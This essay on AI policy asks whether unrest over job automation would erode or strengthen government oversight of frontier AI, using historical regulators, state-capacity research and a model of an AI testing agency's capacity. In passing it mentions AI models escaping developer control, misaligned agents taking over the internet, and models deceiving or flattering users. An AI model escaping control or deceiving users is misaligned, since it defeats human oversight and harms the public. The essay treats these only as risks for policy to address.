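Governments' reliance on AI companies to assess their own models is probably the cheapest kind of dependence to reduce, since even a small body like UK AISI can test leading models itself. But such a body helps only if ministers listen to it, and in an emergency they may find it quicker to phone the companies.

### Where dependence would matter most

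The evidence is weakest for the last two of the four steps, that officials expect restraint to have serious drawbacks and therefore avoid it. The first two have better support. The NHS case and the military's use of Claude in Iran suggest that governments under pressure do turn to technology companies, and replacing Claude took months even though the Pentagon badly wanted to do it.

How much a government loses by restraining AI during a crisis depends on the kind of restraint. Suppose a benefits agency uses one model to answer calls, and testers want a month to examine its successor. The agency loses a month of improvements, which it may hardly notice. If the testers instead find a serious danger in the model the agency already uses, a recall would take away the model that answers its calls. Dependence on AI should therefore do little to prevent testing, but it could make recalls much harder.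 A long pause in training new models would fall in between, since agencies could keep their current models but would get no better ones. Recalls and pauses are also the restraints a government would most need if a model turned out to be very dangerous.

### Buyers, regulators and rival suppliers

A government that buys a lot of AI can attach conditions to its contracts, so dependence may also give it influence. The "any lawful use" demand shows how quickly a big customer can try to change the terms for a whole industry. A government could also use its contracts to require safety tests before it buys a model.

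But an agency buying AI in a crisis will probably press suppliers more on speed and reliability than on catastrophic risk. The money is also limited. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, whereas the company says the blacklisting cost it billions in lost business. The government's power came more from the label than from its spending, and Lin's ruling limits such penalties. As *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes it, the government may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes but may not punish the supplier for refusing.

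The appeals court took a broader view of the government's powers. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If Henderson and Anthropic are right, government pressure could lead companies to weaken their safeguards.

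Dependence on a supplier can also be a reason to regulate it. Governments regulate banks and electricity companies closely because so much would stop working without them. However, such rules often aim to keep the service running. The appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A regulator with the same concern might require AI companies to guarantee access, which could make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model.

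Competition among suppliers is a better answer to operational dependence, because a government with several suppliers can drop one that fails a safety test and keep its services running. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake. In August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, describes generals calling small AI companies they had previously ignored.

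Competition among AI companies doesn't help a government that wants to restrain all of them at once. A pause on training more powerful models would affect every supplier equally, so the government would have no rival to turn to. Companies competing for contracts may also offer fewer restrictions on use. However, according to Axios, the Pentagon turned quickly to OpenAI, whose limits were similar to Anthropic's.

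### AI as a tool for regulators

AI could also make up for some of the capacity a regulator loses. In *Machine learning for environmental monitoring* (2018), Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks trained a model on American water pollution records to predict which sites would fail an inspection. Sending inspectors to the riskiest sites could in theory have found about seven times as many violations. With more realistic limits, such as giving every site some chance of an inspection, it could have found about twice as many.

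That gain doesn't transfer directly to frontier AI, because regulators already know which few companies to inspect. AI would help more with automated testing, which UK AISI already does, and with reading reports. Suppose companies file 1,000 incident reports and each takes half an hour to read. Reading them all would take 500 hours. If a model picked out the 100 most worrying reports, and staff read those plus a random 100 of the rest, they would need only 100 hours. Staff could then use the random sample to estimate how many serious cases the model had missed.

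A regulator that used AI models to check AI systems would depend on the industry it oversees. A company could withdraw its model, and a model might miss flaws that it shares with the systems it is checking. The regulator could reduce both problems by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, or by using one company's model to check another's systems. It would still need experts who could tell when the model was wrong.

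### Gradual disempowerment

A more extreme theory holds that AI could leave governments with little need for their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. Governments need workers to pay taxes, for example. If AI did the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state, governments would have much less reason to represent the public. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

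Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, since many of them depend on oil revenue and give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, though it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

In the dependence argument, the government still needs its citizens. It turns to AI because it fears their anger or has to keep providing their benefits, which gives AI companies influence over it. This dependence could develop within months, and the government could reverse it by finding other suppliers or rebuilding its staff. Gradual disempowerment would probably take much longer and be much harder to undo, because the public would have lost its means of demanding change.

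A government that depends on AI companies could eventually stop needing its citizens' work. If it used AI to police crowds or replace striking officials, it would depend more on those companies and less on public cooperation. A general strike would help show how far this had gone, because a government that depended on AI companies but still needed its citizens' work would have to negotiate with the strikers, while one that no longer needed their work could wait for them to give up.

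## When unrest has made governments stronger

A government that still needs its citizens' work can't just wait for a general strike to collapse. It may have to offer the strikers something, and governments have sometimes offered a safety law with inspectors to enforce it. Several important American regulators were created during crises. If crises usually build more state capacity than they destroy, premise 4, that nothing offsets the loss, is wrong, and unrest over AI could be the most likely route to serious oversight.

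### American regulators that followed a crisis

Share prices in the United States fell by almost 90 per cent between 1929 and 1932. A Senate inquiry then questioned leading bankers in public, and its chief lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, showed that J. P. Morgan and his partners had paid no income tax in 1931 or 1932. In 1933 Congress required companies to disclose their finances when they sold new shares, and in June 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the market. The crash had angered investors, but the hearings gave legislators specific abuses to ban, and many states already had securities laws to copy.

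In January 1969 an offshore oil well blew out near Santa Barbara, California, and fouled miles of beaches. An estimated 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. That December President Richard Nixon merged pollution offices from several departments to form the Environmental Protection Agency, which therefore had experienced staff from its first day. The agency grew from about 4,000 employees in 1970 to about 9,000 in 1973.

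Workplace safety is the best example of unrest itself leading to a regulator. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a federal safety law in January 1968, but Congress didn't pass it. In November an explosion killed 78 coal miners at Farmington, West Virginia. The following February, about 40,000 of the state's miners went on strike until the state agreed to compensate victims of black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Congress passed a mine safety law in 1969 and a general workplace safety law in December 1970, which led to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

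The Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It gave existing regulators new markets to oversee and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a similar agency in 2007, so legislators had a proposal to work from.

| Agency | Main shock | What legislators could build on | Time from shock to creation |
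|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Crash of October 1929 | State securities laws | 4 years 8 months |
| EPA | Oil spill of January 1969 | Existing pollution offices | 1 year 10 months |
| OSHA | Mine explosion of November 1968 | Johnson's failed bill | 2 years 1 month |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Lehman's collapse in September 2008 | Warren's proposal | 1 year 10 months |

Only the miners' strike clearly counts as unrest. Earth Day was peaceful and lasted one day. The biggest protests while Congress worked on Dodd-Frank came from the Tea Party movement, which wanted less government, and Occupy Wall Street began more than a year after the law passed. These cases are better evidence about disasters and scandals than about disorder. They are also all successes, and a fair test would include the crises that produced no regulator.

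Even so, 1970 is hard to reconcile with the idea that unrest simply crowds out other government work. The United States was fighting in Vietnam, and that May students went on strike at hundreds of colleges after soldiers shot and killed four people at Kent State University in Ohio. Nixon and Congress still set up two major regulators in a single month later that year.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew mainly in bursts, during the world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis it gave up some of its new powers but kept others, a pattern Higgs called the ratchet effect. For example, an agency with 1,000 staff might grow to 3,000 in a war and shrink to 1,800 in peacetime, so it would start the next crisis with 1,800.

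Governments also reuse designs from earlier emergencies. The Independent Institute, the book's publisher, notes in its summary that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent money to struggling banks in the Depression, copied a body from the First World War. People who have grown used to a new power during an emergency are also less shocked by it afterwards.

Higgs did not think a crisis alone was enough to make a government stronger. During the depression of 1893–96, unemployment reached 18 per cent and groups of jobless men marched towards Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused because he thought the Constitution left relief to local governments and charities, and enough of the elite agreed with him. By 1933 most of the elite had changed their minds about what a government should do.

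The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that crises explain as much government growth as Higgs thought. In a passage that Econlib (2014) quotes, he points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. The long-term growth of government may have other causes, though a crisis could still determine when a particular agency appears.

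The powers that remain after a crisis may also not be the ones a government needs to oversee AI. Another Econlib article cites Dodd-Frank and the surveillance that followed the September 2001 attacks as recent examples of the ratchet. Riots over lost jobs could similarly leave a government with better-equipped police but no additional AI evaluators.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht makes a related criticism of the American response to Anthropic's Mythos model. The early access in the June 2026 order helps defenders prepare for a model good at hacking, but early access to one good at designing pathogens wouldn't give anyone time to develop and stockpile vaccines. Leicht thinks the government reacted so sharply partly because it had built no capacity for a more limited response.

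### External and internal conflict

*Wars and state capacity* (2008), by the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, offers an explanation for why some conflicts strengthen a state and others weaken it. Their model is about fiscal capacity, the ability to raise taxes. A government has to pay for a tax system now, but the benefits come later, when its rivals may be in power. If the country expects a foreign war, whoever governs will probably spend the money on defence, which protects everyone. If the country is divided, each side expects the other to spend it on its own supporters.

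For example, suppose a tax office costs £10 billion to set up and will raise £20 billion for the next government. If the money will go on defence that both sides value at £20 billion, the present government should build the office even if it expects to lose power. If each side would spend the money only on itself, a government with a 40 per cent chance of staying in power can expect to get back £8 billion, so it won't build the office.

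Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, checked this idea against data from many countries. For each country, they measured the share of years spent in external wars from 1816, or from independence if it came later, to 1975. Countries that had spent more of that time at war later collected more tax as a share of GDP and relied less on tariffs, which are easier to collect than income tax. These countries also had more lending to private borrowers, a sign that their courts enforced contracts. The 2008 paper found that international data on taxes broadly fit the prediction about civil wars too.

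Besley and Persson don't claim that these correlations show causation. Some weaken when countries are compared only with others in the same region, because much of the pattern reflects differences between regions such as western Europe and Africa. Strong states may also have been more likely to go to war, and states that lost their wars may be missing from the data because they no longer exist.

In *The state does not live by warfare alone*, Goenaga, Sabaté and Teorell (2022) followed 27 European and American countries from 1816 to 1913 and found that most wars had no lasting effect on government revenue. The exceptions were very intense wars, including the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War. They argue that rulers build up the state only when they need more than they already control. They also cite research finding that some twentieth-century revolutions, mostly driven by class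 conflict, made states stronger. *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* sets out conditions under which a foreign conflict can lead to civil war instead of uniting a country.

The distinction still matters for AI, because a dangerous AI incident and mass layoffs would probably divide people differently. If a foreign AI system attacked hospitals, or an AI model escaped its developer's control, nearly everyone would have a reason to want better testing. Mass layoffs would set laid-off workers against shareholders in the companies that replaced them. A party that expected to lose the next election might then hesitate to create a powerful AI regulator for its opponents to run. But the model is more useful as a warning about division than as a forecast, because protests are much milder than civil wars and an AI testing body costs far less than a tax system.

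### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

Internal disorder can also frighten a ruling class into sharing power. The Swing riots happened between the British general elections of 1830 and 1831, when very few people could vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and looked at how many of each constituency's seats supporters of electoral reform won in 1831. They found that voters who had experienced the violence firsthand were more likely to elect reformers.

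The new Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832. The election mattered because an earlier reform bill had survived a vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Places with riots might have wanted reform anyway, so an earlier draft of Aidt and Franck's paper compared the same constituencies over time and used instrumental variables. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Franck and other researchers, reports that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe.

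The rioters gained little. The Act mostly gave the vote to middle-class men, and many farm labourers had to wait until 1884. But the reformed Parliament passed the Factory Act of 1833, which provided for Britain's first four factory inspectors. The Health and Safety Executive, which lost so much of its grant after 2010, traces its history back to them. A separate campaign opposed child labour in factories, so the riots were only a small part of the cause.

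Modern democracies can't calm protesters by giving them the vote, because most of them can already vote. Governments would have to offer something else, and people angry about losing their jobs would probably rather have money or limits on automation than better tests for catastrophic risk.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

People who can vote may also punish politicians who seem to side with rioters. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied how Black protest in the 1960s affected American news, opinion and elections. According to PoliSciData's summary, peaceful protests were associated with a rise of 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect. Wasow estimates that it moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, possibly enough to decide the election.

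Both effects seem to have worked through news coverage. Grossmann's *Racial Protest, Violence, and Backlash*, an interview with Wasow, explains that peaceful protests led the media to emphasise civil rights, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters were violent, coverage focused more on restoring order.

Wasow used rainfall as an instrumental variable because riots might have happened mainly in places that were already turning Republican for other reasons. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, fewer riots broke out where it rained, and rain in April had no obvious way to affect votes in November except through the riots.

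The estimate for violence is imprecise. Political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying it directly to the present. Racial attitudes have changed, and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. Protesters against AI would also start with more public sympathy, since most Americans already think the technology is moving too fast.

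Violence didn't stop all reform, either. Congress passed the Fair Housing Act within a week of King's murder, while riots were still going on. The backlash may have helped elect Nixon, who then created the EPA and signed the law that established OSHA. It seems to have hurt the rioters' own cause more than the government's general capacity. If that pattern held for AI, arson at data centres might leave food inspection unaffected but make it harder to pass strict rules on AI.

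### A plan to use unrest

Sterri and Skjelbred want workers' anger to bring about an international ban on frontier AI research. They offer this plan as an alternative to an earlier one by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban and argued that preventing small accidents might make people complacent. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a truly dangerous AI might give no warning, and that companies can dismiss an accident as a fixable fault but would find mass unemployment much harder to explain away.

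Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that it could make sense for campaigners to support faster automation at first and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as job protections or a universal basic income, because slow job losses might not bring workers together. This is the most controversial part of their plan, and they admit that it is ethically dubious. They also accept that unemployment could give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI and could increase the risk of war.

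Another objection is that the unrest would come too late, since companies could build a dangerous model before AI had taken many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will stop paying for better models unless the current ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. But current spending on data centres suggests that investors are willing to pay years in advance, which makes this answer less reassuring.

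In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht identifies a bigger problem. If unemployment reached 10 per cent, people would be angry that AI was everywhere, not that it was improving quickly, and they would demand limits on its use at work. AI companies could obey those limits and keep building more powerful models. For example, a law requiring a human accountant to sign every tax return might satisfy accountants without reducing catastrophic risk.

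The plan could also destroy the workers' trust, which it needs to succeed. Some campaigners would have to encourage automation while others organised the workers it harmed, and Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan might fail if this became public. Workers who learned that their supposed allies had wanted them to suffer more would have good reason to leave the movement. Campaigners would avoid this problem if they only prepared a frontier AI law in case unrest happened anyway.

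### Leicht's window in 2027

Leicht's forecast of a policy window, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), depends more on the electoral calendar than on unrest. Leicht writes that many members of Congress were content to do nothing on AI before the November 2026 midterms. Democrats in particular expected a better deal afterwards and could campaign on the issue in the meantime. Leicht expects that once the new Congress meets in January 2027, far fewer members will want to face voters again without having acted.

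The window for legislation could close by late 2027, when presidential candidates start campaigning. They will want to use the issue to stand out from rivals in their own party, which they couldn't do if the two parties had compromised on it. That leaves less than a year, whereas Dodd-Frank became law 22 months after Lehman collapsed.

Leicht isn't confident that the resulting law would be good, because legislators would mainly want to be seen doing something. They might ban state AI laws in exchange for narrow rules about harms already in the news. Leicht advises specialists to attach their proposals to subjects voters care about. A child safety law could require companies to test whether models deceive or flatter their users, and those tests would also be useful for more dangerous models.

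Large protests could increase the opportunity for reform by making delay more embarrassing. They could also shift the debate to jobs and public order, and negotiators might then leave a less visible subject, such as model testing, out of the deal.

### What changed in autumn 2026

Politicians' attitudes to frontier AI changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In March, *Tech* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reported that even leading Republicans thought a broad AI law would be hard to pass that year. By September, three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

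Much of the pressure came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI development. People familiar with the senators' talks said the main reason for the talks was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety rules.

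Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and set out a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

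AI incidents were the other main cause. Republican senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI to explain its part in a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The attack had begun with one of OpenAI's own tests. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, among other things. The commission was using its existing consumer protection powers, so it didn't need a new law.

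Public anger probably mattered too, though its effect is harder to isolate. Democratic congressman Bill Foster said that AI was consistently among his voters' top concerns. Opposition to data centres was already strong in the spring, but it mostly led to state and local proposals about those centres. The federal shift on frontier AI came after the summer's incidents. This timing suggests that the incidents drew politicians' attention to frontier AI, while public hostility may have made the issue riskier to ignore. No account of the shift attributes it to disorder.

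Trump's change of tone was real but limited. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He announced the Super Intelligence Force three weeks later, and in early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails". But by 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

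British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a Manchester Compact, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

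By early December, most of this was still attention rather than staff, money or law. The clearest exception was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two AI safety laws, according to LaCasse. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Congress had passed no comparable law, and there was no sign that the shift had brought more money to CAISSI or UK AISI. The current Congress was about to end, so early December was too soon to judge whether the attention would lead to anything lasting.

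### What makes the difference

West Virginia's miners had advantages that rioters usually lack. Their strike was largely peaceful and stopped work that the state depended on, and a recent explosion had made the reasons for their anger clear. People protesting about AI have also been overwhelmingly peaceful so far. But they can't control who joins them, and a few more attacks like the one on Sam Altman's home could shift news coverage from AI to crime.

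A ready proposal matters because frightened legislators tend to use whatever is available. Congress had Johnson's safety bill and Warren's plan for a consumer agency before it was willing to pass them. For frontier AI, it already has Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on compulsory testing and Amodei's outline. Fewer proposals address both lost jobs and dangerous models, so a protest movement about jobs could easily end with a law that does nothing about dangerous models.

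Agreement among the elite affects both whether a new body is created and how long it lasts. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which the EPA enforces, by 73 votes to none. Only three Republican senators voted for Dodd-Frank, and Republicans have attacked the consumer bureau it created ever since. AI divides the elite in less familiar ways, since Hawley and Bernie Sanders both want strict limits while leading industry figures disagree with each other. These divisions make an unexpected alliance possible, but the alliance could collapse as soon as one party took the credit.

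Time is the hardest condition to meet for AI. The EPA was able to start quickly because it inherited staff, and a new AI regulator could do the same if CAISSI's experts were still there to join it. A regulator that has to recruit all its staff will take longer. California has until January 2028 to designate its independent organisations and until January 2029 to set up its register of auditors, which is about two and a half years after the attack on Hugging Face.

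## How the speed of AI progress changes the argument

Two and a half years is quick for building a regulator, but AI can change a great deal in that time. As Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it took only four years for models that could hardly produce one sensible line of code to develop into models that write most of the leading AI companies' software. In the 1980s, the EPA took about four years to regain the staff it had lost.

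Faster AI progress would give governments less time to repair any damage from unrest. But very fast progress might produce dangerous models before any serious unrest began.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI's potential research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because companies keep adding chips and getting more work out of each one. While AI's share of research is small, this growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at nearly AI's pace.

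The model accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. Even so, research effort would only need to double roughly every year to produce a century of progress in a decade. In the cautious scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year. This is faster than the required rate, which leaves some room for work that AI can't easily speed up, such as drug trials.

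To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. But people and institutions don't speed up, since politicians still need sleep, elections still follow the calendar and treaties still take years to negotiate. At that pace, about 25 years' worth of technological change would happen in the two and a half years Britain took to build up UK AISI.

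The forecast assumes that AI will match human researchers and keep improving quickly afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse give only about even odds that AI would then improve its own software at an accelerating rate. Later events have made the forecast look more plausible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

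Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest gains in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. A testing body might therefore have to keep up with rapid changes in AI's hacking ability well before new physical technologies became an urgent concern.

### Why job losses may look ordinary at first

In July 2025 Leicht's *AI & Jobs: Two Phases Of Automation* predicted that AI would affect work in two phases. In the first, AI would do some tasks better or more cheaply than people, who would move to other tasks. Demand for software would grow as it got cheaper, and new jobs would appear in building and installing AI. In the second, AI agents would run whole projects without human managers and do so many things well that displaced workers would have few other jobs to move to. Leicht guesses that about five years will separate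 the two phases, partly because political backlash will slow the spread of AI. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) similarly predicts several waves, each needing different policies.

On this account, people who warn of mass unemployment will look wrong for years, and may lose their credibility just before governments need their advice. Even the milder phase leaves some people worse off, though, and Leicht thinks it could create openings for populists and lock in the parties' positions on AI for a long time.

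If job losses look ordinary for several years, the worst unrest may also come later, when AI models are more dangerous. But the five-year gap is a guess, which Leicht based on the difficulty of training AI for work where success is hard to measure and on the view that AI abilities wouldn't improve explosively. AI progress sped up in 2026, which makes a shorter gap more likely.

### Which comes first

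Suppose layoffs cause riots in 2028, the riots end by 2030, and models capable of causing a catastrophe arrive in 2034. An oversight body that lost staff during the riots would have several years to replace them. Legislators might use the time to create a stronger regulator, as Congress did after the miners' strike in West Virginia. Some damage could last, as it did at the CDC, which regained almost none of its public standing in three years. Still, the argument that unrest would leave governments unable to oversee AI is fairly weak in this case.

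The argument is strongest if the unrest and the dangerous models arrive together. The oversight body would lose specialists just when it most needed them, and ministers would have to make decisions about those models while dealing with protests. Even unrest that ends two years before the models arrive would leave the body weakened if recovery takes four years. Faster AI progress makes either case more likely because it shortens the time between the first big job losses and the most dangerous models.

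The argument fails if the dangerous models arrive before the unrest, because the unrest couldn't yet have weakened oversight. This could happen if companies automated their own research long before most offices adopted AI. The milestones in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, follow roughly that order, with AI becoming able to automate AI research fully before it can do nearly all white-collar work. Governments might still fail to control the models, but preventing unrest wouldn't have helped them.

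Leicht acknowledged in 2025 that the worry about a dangerous period after human-level AI doesn't fit explosive growth in AI abilities. Unrest could still matter in that case if many people lost their jobs well before AI could do nearly all office work. It could also matter if the first dangerous models caused no lasting harm, because more dangerous ones might arrive during the unrest that followed.

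By December 2026, AI was advancing much faster than before, while unrest over it remained small. A long recovery between the unrest and the most dangerous models now looks less likely than it did when Leicht wrote. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If his timing is right, dangerous models could easily arrive before mass layoffs.

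### An illustrative testing agency

An example with invented numbers shows how speed and unrest might combine. An agency has 50 specialists who each work 46 weeks a year, or 2,300 specialist-weeks in total. Reviewing one model takes 150 specialist-weeks, so the agency can do about 15 reviews a year.

A quarter of the specialists then leave because of unrest, and the government diverts a fifth of the remaining working time to the emergency. The agency has 1,380 specialist-weeks left, enough for about 9 reviews.

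| Models released each year | Share reviewed without unrest | Share reviewed with unrest |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 77% |
| 24 | 64% | 38% |

Faster releases alone lower the share reviewed more here than unrest alone. Doubling releases from 12 to 24 lowers it by 36 percentage points, while unrest at the slower pace lowers it by 23. If releases rose only to 18, the share would fall by 15 points, less than it does from unrest. The two effects are equal at 20 releases.

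Unrest also reduces oversight more when AI progress is faster. With 12 releases, the agency could do about three more reviews than it needs to without unrest, so unrest leaves only about three models unreviewed. With 24 releases, it has no spare capacity, and unrest raises the number of unreviewed models from about nine to about fifteen.

Spare capacity matters even more if reviews are shorter. If AI tools cut each review to 100 specialist-weeks and everything else stayed the same, the agency could review every model at the slower release pace, even during unrest. With 24 releases a year, it would review 96 per cent without unrest but only 58 per cent with it. Unrest or faster releases alone would leave at most about one model a year unreviewed, but together they would leave about ten.

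A deadline could make the original loss of capacity more damaging. If the agency had only 30 days with each model, a review of 150 specialist-weeks would need 35 people working at once. The full agency could manage that, but after the unrest it would have the equivalent of only 30 people, so it couldn't finish even one review by the deadline.

The percentages may exaggerate the danger, though, because every model counts equally towards them. A sensible agency would review the most capable models first, so reviewing 38 per cent of models could cover well over 38 per cent of the risk.

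### Whether unrest would slow AI

Unrest would do less harm to oversight if it also slowed AI. In the original example, unrest removes 40 per cent of the agency's capacity. Annual releases would have to fall by the same proportion, from 24 to about 14, for the agency to review 64 per cent of them again. They would have to fall by more than 60 per cent, to about nine, for it to review every model. If companies had been releasing only 12 models a year, a fall of about 23 per cent would be enough for the agency to review them all.

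Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* gives three reasons to expect rapid progress to slow itself down. AI companies that grow too fast may become less inventive. Running popular models uses chips that companies could otherwise use to develop new ones. And people who feel threatened by AI will demand crackdowns, especially if it changes their lives suddenly. Leicht contrasts the violent reaction to mechanised weaving with the slower mechanisation of farming, which gave workers time to move to cities. But farm mechanisation also provoked violence, in the Swing riots over threshing machines.

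Opposition to data centres already gives some support to the idea that a backlash could slow AI. After the record first quarter of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed another 45 US projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch counted proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states in the first quarter, and its *Briefing 09/24/2026* describes governments restricting data centres before anyone has proposed one. But companies may finish a delayed project later or build elsewhere. As Leicht points out, decisions made years earlier largely determine how much computing power is available. A blocked data centre might therefore slow AI only long after the agency's specialists had resigned.

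*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to estimate how much computing power opponents would have to block. It measures progress by the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of the computing power used to develop AI also halves the growth rate of task length.

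Suppose releases slow in line with progress, and computing power would otherwise triple in a year. To slow progress by 40 per cent, opponents would have to hold computing power to about 1.9 times its starting level, which would leave companies with about a third less at the end of the year than they would otherwise have. That is a lot for protesters to achieve, especially if companies can build in other countries.

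Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI research is limited by computing power rather than by the supply of researchers, which rules out AI rapidly improving its own software on the same chips. If AI can do that, blocking data centres would slow progress less than their model implies. Leicht concedes that people who expect such a software explosion may not be persuaded by the idea of self-limiting progress.

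Even deliberate attempts to slow AI may not gain much time. In Lifland's model, Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on superintelligence using a model from the same group. The delays are short because companies can continue research with their previous model, which is only slightly worse.

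Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer. These estimates are much shorter than that, and a few months wouldn't be enough to rebuild an agency that had lost a quarter of its specialists. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* doubts that a pause would automatically help society adapt. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have responded slowly to climate change for decades.

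If companies needed the agency's approval before releasing a model, its staff shortage could slow releases. It would still complete only nine reviews a year, but the other 15 models would wait instead of reaching the public unreviewed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest compulsory testing before release as one way to slow the fastest progress. But the queue would give companies a strong reason to lobby against the rule, and a government that relied on AI might agree with them.

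Releases could also fall without making AI any safer. The Windows on Theory essay describes a scenario in which job losses turn the public against AI and slow data centre construction. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government stops companies from releasing new models to the public. The companies keep using their best models for their own research, and the government uses them for national security. In the example, releases might then drop from 24 to nine, and the agency could review all nine without seeing the most capable models.
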